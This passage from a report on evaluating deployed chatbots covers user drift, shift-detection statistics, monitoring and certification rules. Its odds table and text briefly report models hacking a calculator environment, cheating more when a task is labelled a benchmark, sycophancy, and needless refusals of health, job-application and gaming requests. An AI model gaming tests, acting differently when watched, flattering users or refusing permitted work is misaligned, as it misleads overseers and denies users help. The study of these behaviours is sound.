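Apps can also store information about their users, while most tests start from a blank session. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. The researchers then sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

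On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers real users received varied more than the API answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of the answers users received. The other four prompts were benchmark questions on medicine and ethics. The answers users received to the medical questions also varied more, and for one question they included all four possible choices. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so answers to a typical benchmark question would probably vary less.

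Personalization may not explain all of this, because the logged-in users were also using the app, which has its own system prompt. Testing people with brand-new accounts would have helped to separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues came closer to separating them in a second experiment, which used only the API. They gave the models 514 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, each preceded by a made-up profile or a conversation from WildChat, to simulate ten different users. For 13% to 25% of the questions, depending on the model and method, at least one simulated user got an answer that had not appeared in ten blank sessions. Some of those answers would have appeared in ten more blank sessions too, so the true effect is smaller.

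Personalization involves changes in both the product and its users. Switching on a memory feature changes the product, but once it is on, new users bring new memories, so answers can change even though the weights, instructions and tools stay the same.

### How much each cause can explain

The behaviors in these studies appear in anywhere from a few of every 100,000 replies to most replies, so their percentages are hard to compare. For instance, a rate of 60% can't double. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of a behavior are the share of replies that show it divided by the share that don't, and for rare behaviors they are almost the same as the rate.

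| What differed | Behavior and model | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts chosen to be hard, or ordinary traffic | Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 420× |
| Simulated or real environment | Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | At least 8× |
| A line describing the task as a benchmark | Cheating, Fable 5.2 | 7× |
| API or app | Moral sycophancy, DeepSeek | 6× |
| API or app | Four kinds of sycophancy, ChatGPT | 2.5× |
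| Conversations from the previous or current model's period | 20 categories, GPT-5.4 | At most 2.5× |

Most of these are striking cases rather than typical ones, and they come from different models, so they can't be added up. They do suggest looking first at the choice of test prompts, which has by far the largest effect, so a score on hard prompts can't be used to estimate how often users will see a behavior. Changes in the conversations had a smaller effect than the environment had in the worst forecast, and no larger an effect than the choice of interface had for ChatGPT.

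Only the deployment simulation study divides a single gap between causes. The errors from changed conversations and from the test environment multiply, so their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale. For calculator hacking, changed conversations explain at most log 2.5 / log 21, or about 30%, of the error, and the environment explains the rest. For a typical forecast, with an error of 1.5×, changed conversations could explain all of the error or none of it, based on the published figures. The test environment is therefore a more likely cause than the users when an operator's forecast is wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the users are a plausible cause when it is wrong by a factor of two.

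The 2.5× limit applies to one product over a few months in which its users changed gradually. It would not apply to a launch in a new language or the addition of a new tool. Either could bring in types of request that were almost absent from the old traffic, and the rate of a misbehavior tied to those requests could grow by any factor.

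## Detecting that the users have changed

A change in the query mix is much easier to detect than its effect on a model's results. For the hypothetical chatbot whose users moved from coding to health questions, about 40 prompts from each period are enough to show that the share of coding requests fell from 70% to 40%. Showing that the refusal rate rose from 3.9% to 6.1% takes about 1,500 conversations from each period, each graded by a person or program. Operators therefore need separate methods for detecting a change in traffic and for detecting its effect on the properties that matter.

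### Comparing old prompts with new ones

A *two-sample test* gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of applying such tests to the images that reach a deployed model. Most of the methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The embeddings described in the sixth section do the same for prompts.

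One of their tests, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), measures how similar the examples are within each sample and between the two:

MMD² = (average similarity within old) + (average similarity within new) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Suppose two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 otherwise. For the chatbot, MMD² is then 0.54 + 0.385 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.155. It would be zero if the two mixes were the same. Real tests use a *kernel*, a formula that gives partial similarity to prompts with nearby embeddings. To check whether 0.155 could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues ran this test on no more than 1,000 new examples.

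They also trained a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, using half of each sample, and tested it on the other half. An accuracy near 50% means it found no difference. For the chatbot, a classifier given only the topic would do best by guessing "old" for coding prompts and "new" for everything else. It would correctly label 70% of the old prompts and 60% of the new ones, or 65% overall. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, the best possible accuracy is always 50% plus half the total variation distance.

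About 85 test prompts are enough to distinguish a classifier accuracy of 65% from chance, which is 50%. If only 2% of the traffic had changed type, the best possible accuracy would be 51%, and detecting that would take nearly 20,000 test prompts. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean only that the sample was too small or the classifier was poor.

In the experiments, the best detector used the outputs of an image classifier already trained on the old data. A classifier trained to tell old data from new was more useful for explaining a shift, because an operator can inspect the examples it most confidently labels as new. A chatbot operator who did this might notice that many of those prompts were about drug doses.

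Researchers have since adapted these tests to language-model traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for people who send many queries to copy a model. Each query may look ordinary, so the method compares whole windows of traffic with normal traffic. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a nearest-neighbor test for text. Such tests pool two samples and check how often a text's closest neighbors come from its own sample. The paper's benchmark uses human-written and machine-written text, which is relevant to chatbots because programs acting for people may start sending requests that people used to write themselves.

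Two features of real traffic can make these tests too sensitive. Heavy users often reuse templates, so 500 near-copies from one person would count as 500 independent prompts. Shuffling whole users instead of single prompts avoids this. Traffic also changes on a regular schedule. For example, personal use of Claude rises at weekends. An operator can allow for this by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, or by basing the alarm threshold on how much ordinary weeks differ.

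Tests on prompts alone cannot detect when the safe answers change, for example because more of the people asking about skipping breakfast take insulin. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the general point that tests on inputs assume a fixed link between inputs and outcomes, an assumption operators usually cannot verify.

### Summaries of what people ask

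A test can show that prompts have changed without showing what people now want. Reading the conversations would show that, but there are too many of them and they are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to summarize them. A language model records each conversation's topic, language and other attributes, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups conversations with similar topics into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and another model removes any summaries that still contain private information.

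Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. Summarizing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could summarize that many every week for around $2,500 a year.

Clio found uses that few test designers would have thought to include. People asked Claude to interpret dreams, run tabletop role-playing games and model traffic flow. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected risks after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

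Analysts can also use the summaries to anticipate changes in over-refusal. Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications, some security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If more job seekers or gamers started using Claude, the rate of false flags would rise even if the classifiers stayed the same. Analysts can color Clio's map of clusters by growth or by the share of requests refused, which would help them find a growing use that the model handles badly.

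To measure a shift with Clio, an operator should cluster the conversations from both periods together and compare each cluster's share of the conversations in each period. Two separate runs may divide the same conversations differently, which would look like a change of users. Clio also can't show that a use is absent, because it drops small clusters and isn't designed to find rare behavior.

Google's system Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has a formal privacy guarantee called *differential privacy*, which limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any published result. Urania adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. It then writes summaries from a fixed list of keywords, without looking at the conversations again. A fixed list might have no word for a new use, so Liu and colleagues also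 tried a version that adds words from the private conversations. Google has since applied Urania to requests for its Nano Banana image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who has hundreds of them. Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic chats and showed that its safeguards can fail to keep medical details private.

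In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that an outside audit failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who might exploit this wider access. Kairouz also worked on Urania, so the criticism comes partly from the designers of a rival system, but that doesn't make the demonstration less convincing.

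Operators can also monitor traffic without keeping the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes ProxyDrift, which represents queries by structured attributes and compares how common each attribute is over time. It runs in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and some of the attributes help predict user satisfaction. It would presumably miss changes that the attributes don't describe.

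### Grading samples of real conversations

To find out whether a change matters, operators can grade a random sample of conversations in each period and compare the rates. The number needed from each period is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The constant 7.85 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

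| Change to detect | Graded conversations per period |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate rises from 3.9% to 6.1% | 1,500 |
| Refusal rate for health questions rises from 6% to 8% | 2,600 about health |
| Fairness gap in refusals grows from 0 to 2.2 points | 2,800 from each group |
| A rare failure doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Detecting a change in the fairness gap takes more data because the change depends on four rates, one for each group in each period, and chance affects all of them. Detecting a change in the rare failure takes by far the most because 235,000 conversations would contain only about 24 failures in the first period and 47 in the second.

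Grading that many conversations would require an AI grader, and its mistakes could easily outnumber the real failures. If the grader wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000, a doubling of the real failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would raise the measured rate only from 11 to 12 in 10,000. Detecting that change would take about 1.8 million conversations per period. Having people check every flagged reply would solve most of this problem with little work, since there would be only a few hundred.

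Grading each request type and user group separately shows where a change occurred. But with 20 types and two groups, an operator would run 40 tests per period and could expect two false alarms even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold for each test fixes this but roughly doubles the number of conversations needed.

### Checking continuously without more false alarms

Repeating a test has the same problem as running many tests at once. An operator who ran an independent test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, confirmed in simulations that an ordinary test soon exceeds its stated error rate if someone checks it as each new result arrives. They propose a *sequential* test, which an operator can check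 at any time. For the chatbot, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a measure (whether the model refused), a tolerance (1 percentage point) and the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm (5%).
2. It grades 1,000 conversations from launch. The model refused 39 of them, so the launch rate is probably below 5.3%. This upper bound uses half of the 5% error allowance.
3. It adds the tolerance, which puts the alarm line at 6.3%.
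4. It grades new conversations as they arrive. After each one, it calculates a lower bound on the new refusal rate, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone looks. This uses the other half of the allowance.
5. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds 6.3%, and otherwise returns to step 4.

This operator would probably never get an alarm, because the new refusal rate of 6.1% is below the alarm line. Grading 10,000 launch conversations instead of 1,000 would lower the line to about 5.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of steps 2 and 3, which suits an operator who has promised to keep the rate under 5%.

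One kind of lower bound is based on imaginary bets. The operator starts with $1 and bets that the refusal rate is above 5%. Suppose each refusal multiplies the money by 1.22 and each answer multiplies it by 0.988. At a true rate of 5%, the bets about break even on average, and at any lower rate they lose money on average. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

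If the true rate is 6.1%, reaching $20 takes about 2,500 conversations on average, though the wait varies a lot. If the rate is 9.6%, which would happen if all the lost coding traffic had gone to security questions, well-chosen bets would get there in about 170. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives that, in general, more harmful changes take less time to detect. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the best bets depend on the new rate, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

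When the rate may drift, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a late change. Suppose the refusal rate stays at 3.9% for a year and then jumps to 6.1%. If traffic is steady, the average won't pass 5% for another year.

To deal with this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every conversation and raising an alarm whenever any test raises one. The operator then has to accept occasional false alarms. If each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms will be at least 100,000 conversations apart on average.

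### Alarms about harmless changes

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports four datasets, including ones on bank marketing and hospital readmission, in which the data changed without a meaningful drop in a model's accuracy. Every detector that did not measure harm still easily told the old data from the new. But a drop counted as meaningful only if it was at least 4.84 percentage points, a threshold set by the sample size. The chatbot's rise of 2.2 points would have counted as harmless by that standard, although it broke the operator's promise.

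The size of a shift is an unreliable guide to harm. In Seegmiller and Preum's experiments, larger shifts over time came with more losses, but shifts between user groups, which were the smallest on average, came with about twice as many losses as shifts over time. People can also misjudge which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested a model that reads them. Moving and reshaping the digits slightly looked the least serious to them, but it was the only distortion that consistently harmed the model's accuracy.

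As a quick check after an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the examples that most clearly belong to the new data and seeing whether the model gets them right. For a chatbot, that would mean grading replies to the prompts least like the old ones. If the model handles those well, the shift is probably harmless. If it doesn't, the operator still needs to grade replies to a random sample of new prompts, because the most unusual prompts may be much harder than the average new one.

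*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid these alarms. It ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on old cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and nobody could consistently make money by betting on the ranks, so steady winnings are evidence of a change. When the inputs change, WATCH reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones, so that a mild change doesn't produce winnings. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone, and the two results together suggest a cause.

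| Test on inputs | Main test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs changed, but reweighting accounts for it |
| Alarm | Alarm | The new inputs are too different from the old ones |
| No alarm | Alarm | The same inputs now have different correct answers |

On medical spending data with a harmless shift, a standard betting test raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On three tabular datasets with harmful shifts, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while the sequential test from Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. But WATCH's advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets when Prinster and colleagues compared versions of both methods designed to detect a change at an unknown time. They have also corrected their theory, which had left out a necessary assumption, and say this doesn't affect the experiments.

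Nobody has shown that WATCH works for chatbots. The experiments used tables and images, and every case had a known correct answer. The diagnosis would also be less certain for a chatbot, because a deployed system can drift when its model, tools or refusal policy change, and not only when its prompts do (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). An operator who saw an alarm only on the main test would have to rule out those other changes, for example by rerunning a fixed set of old prompts.

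### Changes in a small group

Suppose the model refuses 4% of requests from every group, and then its refusal rate for a group that sends 2% of the traffic rises to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 4.32%. Detecting the change from the overall rate would take about 61,000 graded conversations per period, but sampling the group separately would reduce that to fewer than 100.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, lists this kind of subgroup check among the standard techniques. But the operator has to know which group to check, and a new group of users may not fit any existing category.

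*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a partial remedy called SHIFT, which looks for any large enough subgroup whose results have become much worse. In one example, SHIFT found evidence that a model for detecting toxic comments on online articles had become more than 5% less accurate for some subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments. A language model and human reviewers then found that those comments were more often about politics, race and identity. With a 5% minimum, SHIFT could miss the 2% group above. A lower minimum would catch smaller groups but require more graded data.

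Clio and Urania both hide small clusters to protect privacy, which makes small groups of users harder to find. For its safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without a minimum cluster size and lets only a few authorized staff see the results. Operators could do the same to look for small groups that the model serves badly.

### Graders that make more mistakes for some users

A grader's errors can also make a change in users look harmful. Suppose 5% of a model's replies contain false statements, both for users who write standard English and for dialect speakers. An AI grader catches all of these, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct replies to standard English users and 6% of those to dialect speakers. The measured rate of false replies is then 5.95% for standard English users and 10.7% for dialect speakers, so an auditor would report a fairness gap of almost 5 percentage points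 that doesn't exist. If dialect speakers grew from 10% to 40% of users, the overall measured rate would rise from 6.4% to 7.9%, and the operator might conclude that the model had become less truthful.

OpenAI's study of users' names offers some evidence that graders' errors vary, since GPT-4o matched human raters less often on race than on gender.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct an AI grader with a small number of human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

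corrected rate = AI's rate on the large sample + (humans' rate − AI's rate on the small sample)

For the dialect speakers, people would find false statements in about 5% of the small sample, while the AI grader would flag 10.7%. Subtracting this 5.7-point difference from the grader's rate on the large sample gives the correct 5%. Because people keep labeling new samples, the overall rate stays unbiased even if the users change. Correcting the fairness gap, however, requires separate labels for each group. About 500 labels for the dialect speakers would estimate the grader's bias for that group to within 2 points. The labelers also need to understand the dialect, because the method treats their labels as the truth.

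Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one human-style label for every 15 AI labels. The test questions became harder partway through, and the model's average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for the human-style labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a better AI grader, the average alarm came at about step 450. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that might lead an operator to withdraw a model.

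### Measuring fairness without recording who people are

To measure a fairness gap in live traffic, an operator has to know which group each user belongs to. Many users would rather not tell a chatbot company their race or religion, and a database of such facts could do harm if it leaked. Anthropic's Clio doesn't support analysis by location, partly to prevent misuse, so Anthropic can't use it to check whether people in one region get more refusals than people in another.

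Differential privacy solves only part of this problem. An operator could publish noisy counts of refusals for each group, and at a common privacy setting each count would typically be off by only one or two. Protecting a person who has up to 50 conversations would take 50 times as much noise, which could be larger than the counts for a small group. The operator would still have to hold the group labels, since the noise protects only the published counts.

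Some checks need no labels. The paired prompts in the fourth section show whether a model answers differently when a user seems to belong to another group. Bounds on the error rate for each type of request also limit how large the gap between groups can be, provided the model treats similar requests alike. Neither method shows what real members of each group ask, and differences in what they ask can create a gap on their own.

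Another option is to ask volunteers to state their group and let the operator grade their conversations. However, people who agree may use the chatbot differently from people who refuse.

Survey researchers use a technique called *randomized response* for sensitive questions. With two groups, each user's device could report the correct group with a probability of 75% and the wrong one otherwise, so no single report would reveal much. The device would have to choose its answer once and reuse it, because repeated random answers would soon reveal the true group. If the groups are equal in size, the measured gap between them is half the true gap, so the operator can double it. This is more reliable than guessing groups from dialect, because the operator knows the exact error rate.

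The method needs about four times as much data as it would with true group labels. Detecting a 2.2-point change in the gap would take 11,000 conversations from each group per period. The method also works badly for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of users, about 94% of the people reported as members would belong to the other group.

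## What a certificate issued before deployment can promise

A warning that users have changed does little good unless someone has to act on it. Most of the laws and audit rules that require operators to reassess a system do so when the system or its purpose changes, or after a set time. The table shows what makes an earlier assessment lapse under five sets of rules.

| Rules | Elapsed time | Changed model | Changed purpose | Changed users |
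|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for certificates from outside bodies (4 or 5 years) | Yes, if substantial | Yes | No, but monitoring continues |
| EU code for general-purpose models | About every 6 months for a company's most capable models | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Only if it affects the most severe risks |
| New York City hiring audits | Yes, after 1 year | Not stated | Not stated | No, but audits normally use data on real applicants |
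| US medical device rules | No | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if major | No |
| California frontier-AI law | Yearly review of the company's safety framework | Yes, if substantial | No | No |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 10 in the European Commission's online edition requires their test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must suit the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting. Of the rules in the table, this is the closest to a requirement on the test mix. But general-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems, so it usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that refuses too many health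 questions.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the requirements, in a procedure called a *conformity assessment*. For hiring and most other Annex III uses, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body. Certificates from outside bodies last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. But according to the July 2026 regulation, the only Annex III systems that outside bodies currently assess are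 biometric ones, so a hiring tool's self-assessment has no expiry date.

### Whether an unchanged system with new users escapes reassessment

A provider could argue that a change in users alone never requires it to reassess a system. Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as "a change to an AI system" that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. Article 3 also defines an AI system as a machine-based system, so the users are not part of it and a change in users would not count as a modification.

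This argument works if the stated purpose already covers the new users. Suppose a supplier assesses a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. A year later, many more applicants are over 50 or write imperfect English. The tool may now rank people less accurately, but neither the tool nor its purpose has changed. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of relevant changes and doesn't mention users.

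The argument is weaker if someone uses the tool more widely. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a retailer that extends such a tool to every job it advertises, with no new features or data. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers this case ambiguous. Under Article 3, a system's purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents, so a tool assessed for shop assistants may have a new purpose when it ranks accountants. Recital 128 supports that reading because it says a system should count as new when its purpose changes. But a recital cannot override the article it explains, and the article requires a change to the system.

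Under other provisions of the Act, a change of use can matter on its own. A company that turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the underlying model is the same. CERRE is less sure about an office assistant that personnel staff start using to summarize and compare CVs. In that case only the query mix has changed, and nobody has built or relabeled anything.

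A system's users can also be other programs. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set how closely the patients are monitored afterward. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan that the system's original assessment allowed. The second system is unchanged but now receives scores unlike those in its tests, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification.

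Even if a provider avoids reassessment, Article 72 requires it to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout the system's lifetime and to check that the system still complies. If the shop-job supplier learns that its applicants no longer resemble those in its test data, it will struggle to argue that the data are still representative. If it then retrains the tool, the retraining could count as a substantial modification. The Act might therefore require a new assessment when the supplier retrains the tool, but not when its applicants change. The Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans, due by September 2, 2027, may clarify how closely providers must watch their users.

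Article 27 is the clearest exception to the provider's argument, because it deals directly with changes in the people affected. It wouldn't cover the retailer, but public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must list the groups that a high-risk system is likely to affect. They must update the list if they judge that those groups have changed. This duty falls on the organization using the system and doesn't require a new test.

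The loophole is wider for older systems. Under the July 2026 regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules, as long as the design stays the same. A tool first sold in November 2027 could rank applicants for new private employers in 2032 without ever having had a conformity assessment. Significantly improving the design would end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason not to improve it.

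### Rules with other triggers

The EU's voluntary code of practice covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its safety chapter asks developers to explain why a model's severe risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must update their report if the model's use changes materially. This report resembles the certificate described below, but it covers only *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it would not cover a rise in needless refusals.

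The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers that sign the code must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking these risks. Someone should therefore notice a change of users that makes a severe risk worse. The JRC, the Commission's research center, also proposes deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one by measuring how much its behavior has changed. This would not detect a change in who uses an unmodified model.

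In New York City, whether a bias audit is still valid depends mainly on its age. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

A hiring tool's impact ratio can change even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants with shop experience and 20% of those without. In group A, 60% have experience, so the tool selects 38% of the group. In group B, 40% have experience, so it selects 32%. The impact ratio is 32/38, or 0.84. If only 20% of the next year's group B applicants have experience and group A is unchanged, the tool selects 26% of group B and the ratio falls to 0.68. This is below 0.8, a common warning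 line for discrimination in American hiring, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

The next audit would normally catch this because auditors must use data on real applicants if enough exist. But the change could go unnoticed for up to a year. An employer that has never used the tool may also rely on data from other employers, whose applicants could be very different. And auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

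The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally clears medical devices without an expiry date. Manufacturers need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Relabeling an adult device for children would normally require one. If a hospital's patients gradually get older, the device and its label stay the same, so the rule doesn't apply. The FDA can also approve a plan for future model updates in advance, which makes the model easier to change but doesn't require manufacturers to respond when the patients change.

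The FDA has recognized the problem in two documents, neither of which requires anyone to retest. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, and listed changes in patient demographics and user behavior among the possible causes of worse performance.

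State laws on frontier AI deal with catastrophic risks. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must list the model's supported languages and intended uses, which is the closest the law comes to describing a user population. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could add an outside check on a developer's safety framework, but these laws don't require anyone to check whether a model's users still resemble the people in its tests.

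### A certificate with conditions

A *conditional certificate* would state the assumptions about users and requests behind its results, and would lapse when monitoring shows that those assumptions no longer hold. The formal fairness certificates in the third section do this using a mathematical distance between populations. An operator can more simply use the share of each request type.

The hypothetical chatbot from the second section refused 3.9% of requests at launch, and its operator promised to keep the rate under 5%. But allowing for chance, the operator's test of 1,000 prompts showed only that the launch rate was probably below 4.9%, so the operator could be confident of keeping the promise only if the mix of users barely changed.

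Suppose the operator instead tests 2,000 prompts of each type, half from group A and half from group B, and finds the same refusal rate for each type as before. It could then issue this certificate:

| Part | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Users and query mix assumed | Adults writing in English; 70% coding, 20% health, 10% security |
| Results by type and group | Refusal rates of 1%, 6% and 20%, with no significant difference between groups A and B |
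| Worst result over a range of mixes | 4.5% (4.9% allowing for chance) if health stays between 15% and 25% of requests and security between 8% and 12% |
| Not covered | Children, other languages, legal questions and any other untested type |
| What triggers a review | Health or security leaves its range for a month, untested types exceed 1% of traffic, or a graded sample shows a higher refusal rate |

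The worst result comes from the mix in the range with the most health and security questions:

0.63 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.12 × 20% = 4.53%

If the traffic moved steadily from the launch mix to the later one over a year, the share of health questions would pass 25% after about ten weeks, and the refusal rate would pass 5% after six months. An operator that took a month to confirm the change would still have more than two months to act before breaking its promise. An annual audit would find the problem six months after the promise was broken.

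Repeating the old test wouldn't help at that point, because the unchanged chatbot would refuse each type of request at the same rate. The operator has to either withdraw the promise or change the chatbot. Ending the needless refusals of health questions would bring the rate back under 5%. The operator would then need to test the changed chatbot, at least on health questions and anything else the change might have affected.

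The shares alone don't reveal every problem. If more of the health questions concerned drug doses and the refusal rate for health rose to 8%, as in the second section, the chatbot could refuse just over 5% of requests without the mix leaving its stated range. So the certificate also needs a trigger based on graded conversations. The sequential tests from the previous section would suit this.

Overall traffic can also be within the certificate's range when one group's traffic is not. If group A sends 90% of requests with the launch mix and group B sends 10% with the later mix, health makes up 22.5% of all traffic and security 10.5%. Both shares are within range and the overall refusal rate is only 4.1%, but the chatbot refuses 6.1% of group B's requests. A certificate meant to protect each group must therefore apply its range to each group's traffic separately. If both groups' mixes were within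 range and the chatbot refused each type of request at the same rate for both groups, the fairness gap would be at most 1.3 percentage points, because the lowest refusal rate within the range is 3.3%.

The list of exclusions would be useful even without the rest of the certificate. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% list the risks they leave out. A buyer who reads that a test excluded legal questions knows to ask about them.

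Honesty measures could use the same format, but request types may not be the right categories for them. Sycophancy, for example, can increase as conversations get longer, so a certificate for it should also state the assumed conversation lengths and whether the product remembers earlier chats.

### Objections to conditional certificates

No certificate can list every group of users. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, and testing each group with 100 prompts for each of 20 request types would take about two million prompts. Auditors can realistically cover only a few large or especially vulnerable groups, and the certificate should name those groups so that nobody assumes it covers the rest. Limits on the error rate for each request type give other groups some protection, but only if the model treats them the same way as the tested groups.

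Operators often don't know who belongs to which group either. The July 2026 regulation makes it easier to find out by letting providers and deployers of AI systems use sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and no other data would work, and most have no duty to do it. They also can't pass the data to other parties, so an outside auditor might have to check the operator's calculations without seeing anyone's group. The regulation therefore only partly answers this objection.

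Developers hold the traffic data and could report whatever mix of conversations suits them. For a consumer app, an auditor could instead classify a random sample of conversations on the developer's computers and publish only the share of each type. The developer would still control access, so an auditor without a legal right to choose the sample would have to trust the developer to some extent.

When other companies build a model into their products, its developer may not have data on the mix of queries it receives. CERRE notes that providers with many API customers may be unable to monitor every use. The overall refusal rate depends on each query type's share of the mix and its refusal rate, so the developer could publish refusal rates by type and each customer could combine them with its own query mix. A hospital and a software company would get different overall rates from the same figures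 because their users ask different kinds of questions. Each customer would also have to test any system prompt or filter it added, because these can change the rates.

A more serious danger is that companies will narrow a certificate's scope to avoid responsibility. If the hypothetical operator excluded health questions, its certificate would look excellent even while many of its users got worse service. CERRE points out that providers can already choose strategically how broadly to define their first assessment under the EU Act.

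Regulators can limit this. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if a company's marketing or examples promote them. Regulators could also require each certificate to show the share of current traffic it covers, so buyers would see when that share fell. A certificate that excluded health questions at launch would have left 20% of requests uncovered then and 45% by the end of the year.

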